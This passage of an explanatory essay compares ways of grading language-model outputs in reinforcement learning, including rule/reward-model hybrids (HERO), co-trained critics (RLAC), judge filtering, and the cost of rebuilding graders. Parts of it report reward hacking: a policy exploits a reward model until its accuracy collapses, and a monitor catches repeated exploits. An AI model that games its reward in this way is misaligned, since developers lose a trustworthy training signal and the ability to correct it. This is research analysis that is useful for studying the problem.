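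Training on filtered tasks improved results on two versions of SWE-bench and made little difference on a third. The filter makes test results more faithful, and the developer pays for it once per task. Even at $2 per task, filtering would add only about 3 cents to each label if the policy attempted each task 64 times.

Filtering a model's outputs was less clearly worthwhile. The Qwen Team used simple rules to remove broken attempts at writing whole code repositories, which left 19,050. An LLM judge then selected about half of these for fine-tuning.

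| Training data | Best benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4 |
| Random sample of 9,139 attempts | 21.6 |
| 9,139 attempts that the judge selected | 23.5 |
| All 19,050 attempts | 24.8 |

The judge's selection was better than a random one of the same size. Using every attempt gave the highest score but took more training steps, since that model had scored only 21.2 at step 450. Using the judge therefore saved some training, but the developer had to pay for it to assess all 19,050 attempts.

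### A reward model that can't overrule the rule

Rules and reward models make different mistakes when they mark mathematics. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested both on 750 answers to problems whose answers are hard to compare automatically. The best rule accepted 68% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. A reward model with a lenient threshold accepted 92% of the right answers but also 46% of the wrong ones. Youden's J is 0.68 for the rule and 0.45 for the reward model.

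HERO (hybrid ensemble reward optimization) uses a rule to accept or reject each answer, and uses the reward model only to rank answers within each group. In one setting, rejected answers get a reward between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose the rule accepts two answers that the reward model scores at 2 and 6, and rejects two that it scores at 1 and 9. The accepted answers get 0.95 and 1.05, and the rejected ones −0.05 and 0.05. A rejected answer can't get a higher reward than an accepted one, however high its reward model score.

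This protection also preserves the rule's mistakes, since a right answer that the rule wrongly rejects still loses to every accepted answer in its group. The reward model helps mainly when the rule scores all the rollouts in a group the same, because the rule alone would then provide no training signal. In those groups, however, the reward model alone determines which rollouts are reinforced. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even tiny differences in reward can produce full-size updates.

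Tao and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 2,000 problems of each kind. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. "Checkable" means the rule can reliably mark the answers.

| Reward | Trained on checkable problems: checkable tests | Trained on checkable problems: hard-to-check tests | Trained on hard-to-check problems: checkable tests | Trained on hard-to-check problems: hard-to-check tests |
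|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Rule | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

HERO did best in every column, but its lead over the better single grader was only about two points after training on hard-to-check problems, where developers most need a better grader. GPT-4o marked the hard-to-check tests by comparing each answer with a reference, so those results also depend on GPT-4o's accuracy.

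Adding the two rewards in fixed proportions brought almost no benefit over the rule alone. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one also made little difference. HERO therefore adds only the compute needed to run a fairly small reward model, though every problem still needs a reference answer.

It is less clear how well HERO resists exploitation. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then to almost zero. The reward model's results in the table presumably come from before such a collapse. HERO's accuracy stayed high for 300 steps on checkable problems, but training with the reward model alone didn't cause a collapse on those either.

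### A critic that learns alongside the policy

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy and part of its grader against each other. The policy writes a short biography, and a second language model, the critic, picks out a claim it considers false. A validator then checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the policy receives 0. If it is true, the rewards are reversed. The validator also confirms that the claim appears in the biography, so the critic can't win by inventing one.

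The method resembles debate, in which an opponent directs the judge to the weakest part of an answer. Training with it raised the share of correct claims from 65.3% to 88.9% for a policy with 8 billion parameters, using 76,800 checks. When the validator examined every claim, the policy reached 86.7% after 438,949 checks. If people did the checking for 8 cents per claim, the cost would fall from about $35,000 to $6,100, though the developer would also have to train and run the critic.

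This experiment doesn't test whether debate helps people judge work that they couldn't assess alone, because the validator could look up each claim.

Wu and colleagues also trained a smaller policy against a critic that did not learn during training, and against a validator that gave random verdicts.

| Training | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
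| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Learning critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |
| Random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |

The frozen critic did slightly better on the main measure, the share of correct claims, but by less than the usual variation between training runs. Wu and colleagues point out that the policy trained with the frozen critic made fewer claims. The learning critic led to 3.81 more correct claims per biography and 1.07 more false ones, so its biographies are better only if a false claim does less harm than about 3.6 correct claims do good.

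The frozen critic also became less useful during training. By the end, about 81% of the claims it picked out were true, compared with about 60% for the learning critic. In a coding version, where the critic proposed inputs that might expose a bug, the frozen critic's success rate fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the learning critic's stayed above 39%. Some decline is expected as a policy makes fewer mistakes, but Wu and colleagues found that the frozen critic also kept proposing slight variations on earlier inputs.

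The effect on the finished policy was small. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the policy solved 93.3% with the learning critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems.

### Must the grader improve with the policy?

The Qwen Team infers from repeated exploits that no fixed reward keeps working and that graders must "co-evolve" with policies, but *The Verification Horizon* does not test this directly. A direct test would train the same policy twice, once with a frozen grader and once with a grader that the developer keeps updating. The team compared its regularly updated hack monitor with no monitor, not with a monitor whose list of tricks stayed the same. The team lists a training loop in which grader and policy improve together as future work.

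The comparison by Wu and colleagues comes closer to such a test. It supports the claim that a frozen critic loses some of its value, but the policy trained against the frozen critic still improved greatly.

The conclusion does not hold for every fixed reward, since an exact arithmetic checker or Freivalds' check does not become easier to fool as the policy improves. Such a grader can still stop being useful once the policy gets every task right, because all rollouts then earn the same reward. The Qwen Team counts this "saturation" as a second way for a reward to fail, but here the developer needs harder tasks rather than a new grader. The conclusion is more plausible for graders with systematic errors, because a stronger policy may trigger errors that a weaker one never did.

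Changing a grader can also make it worse. When the Qwen Team added more detailed rules to the instructions for its repository judge, the judge picked the best attempt 59.6% of the time, down from 67.4%. The team could detect the drop because it had the repositories' own tests for comparison.

### The cost of continual repair

If a developer has to keep rebuilding a grader, extending the run no longer lowers the cost per label, because *N* in the cost formula becomes the number of labels between rebuilds. A reward model trained on human-labelled pairs costs about $86,500, or 0.7 cents per label over 12.8 million labels. Replacing it every 128,000 labels would raise the cost to 68 cents per label, or $8.7 million in total. The LLM judge for therapy conversations would cost $410,000 for the same 12.8 million labels.

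Replacing a reward model trained on AI-labelled pairs equally often costs about 1 cent per label, but the new model may inherit the labelling model's errors. Smaller repairs could also be affordable. If each repair needs only 1,000 new expert labels at $4 each, it adds 3 cents to each of the therapy judge's labels, roughly doubling their cost. Gao and colleagues' fitted formula suggests that rebuilding more often brings diminishing returns.

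These repairs also need a source of correct labels. In the experiment with random verdicts, the policy ended up slightly worse than before training, even though the critic was still learning. The interactive web judge needs fewer human labels because the browser shows whether a button works, but people still have to decide what the button should do.

In Wu and colleagues' coding experiment, the reference solutions used to check programs could themselves contain errors. The programming problems came without reference solutions, so a language model wrote some, and the researchers kept those that passed the existing tests. The validator then ran each of the critic's inputs on both the policy's program and the reference solution, and counted any difference in output as a bug.

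In the sorting example, the critic might propose a list with two Smiths. The list exposes the faulty function only if the reference solution keeps both records. If the reference solution has the same bug, the results match and the policy earns the reward, however good the critic is.

The theorem by Dorner and colleagues implies that expert labels also become harder to replace as the policy catches up with the judge. This is when a developer who updates the judge to keep up with the policy needs those labels most.
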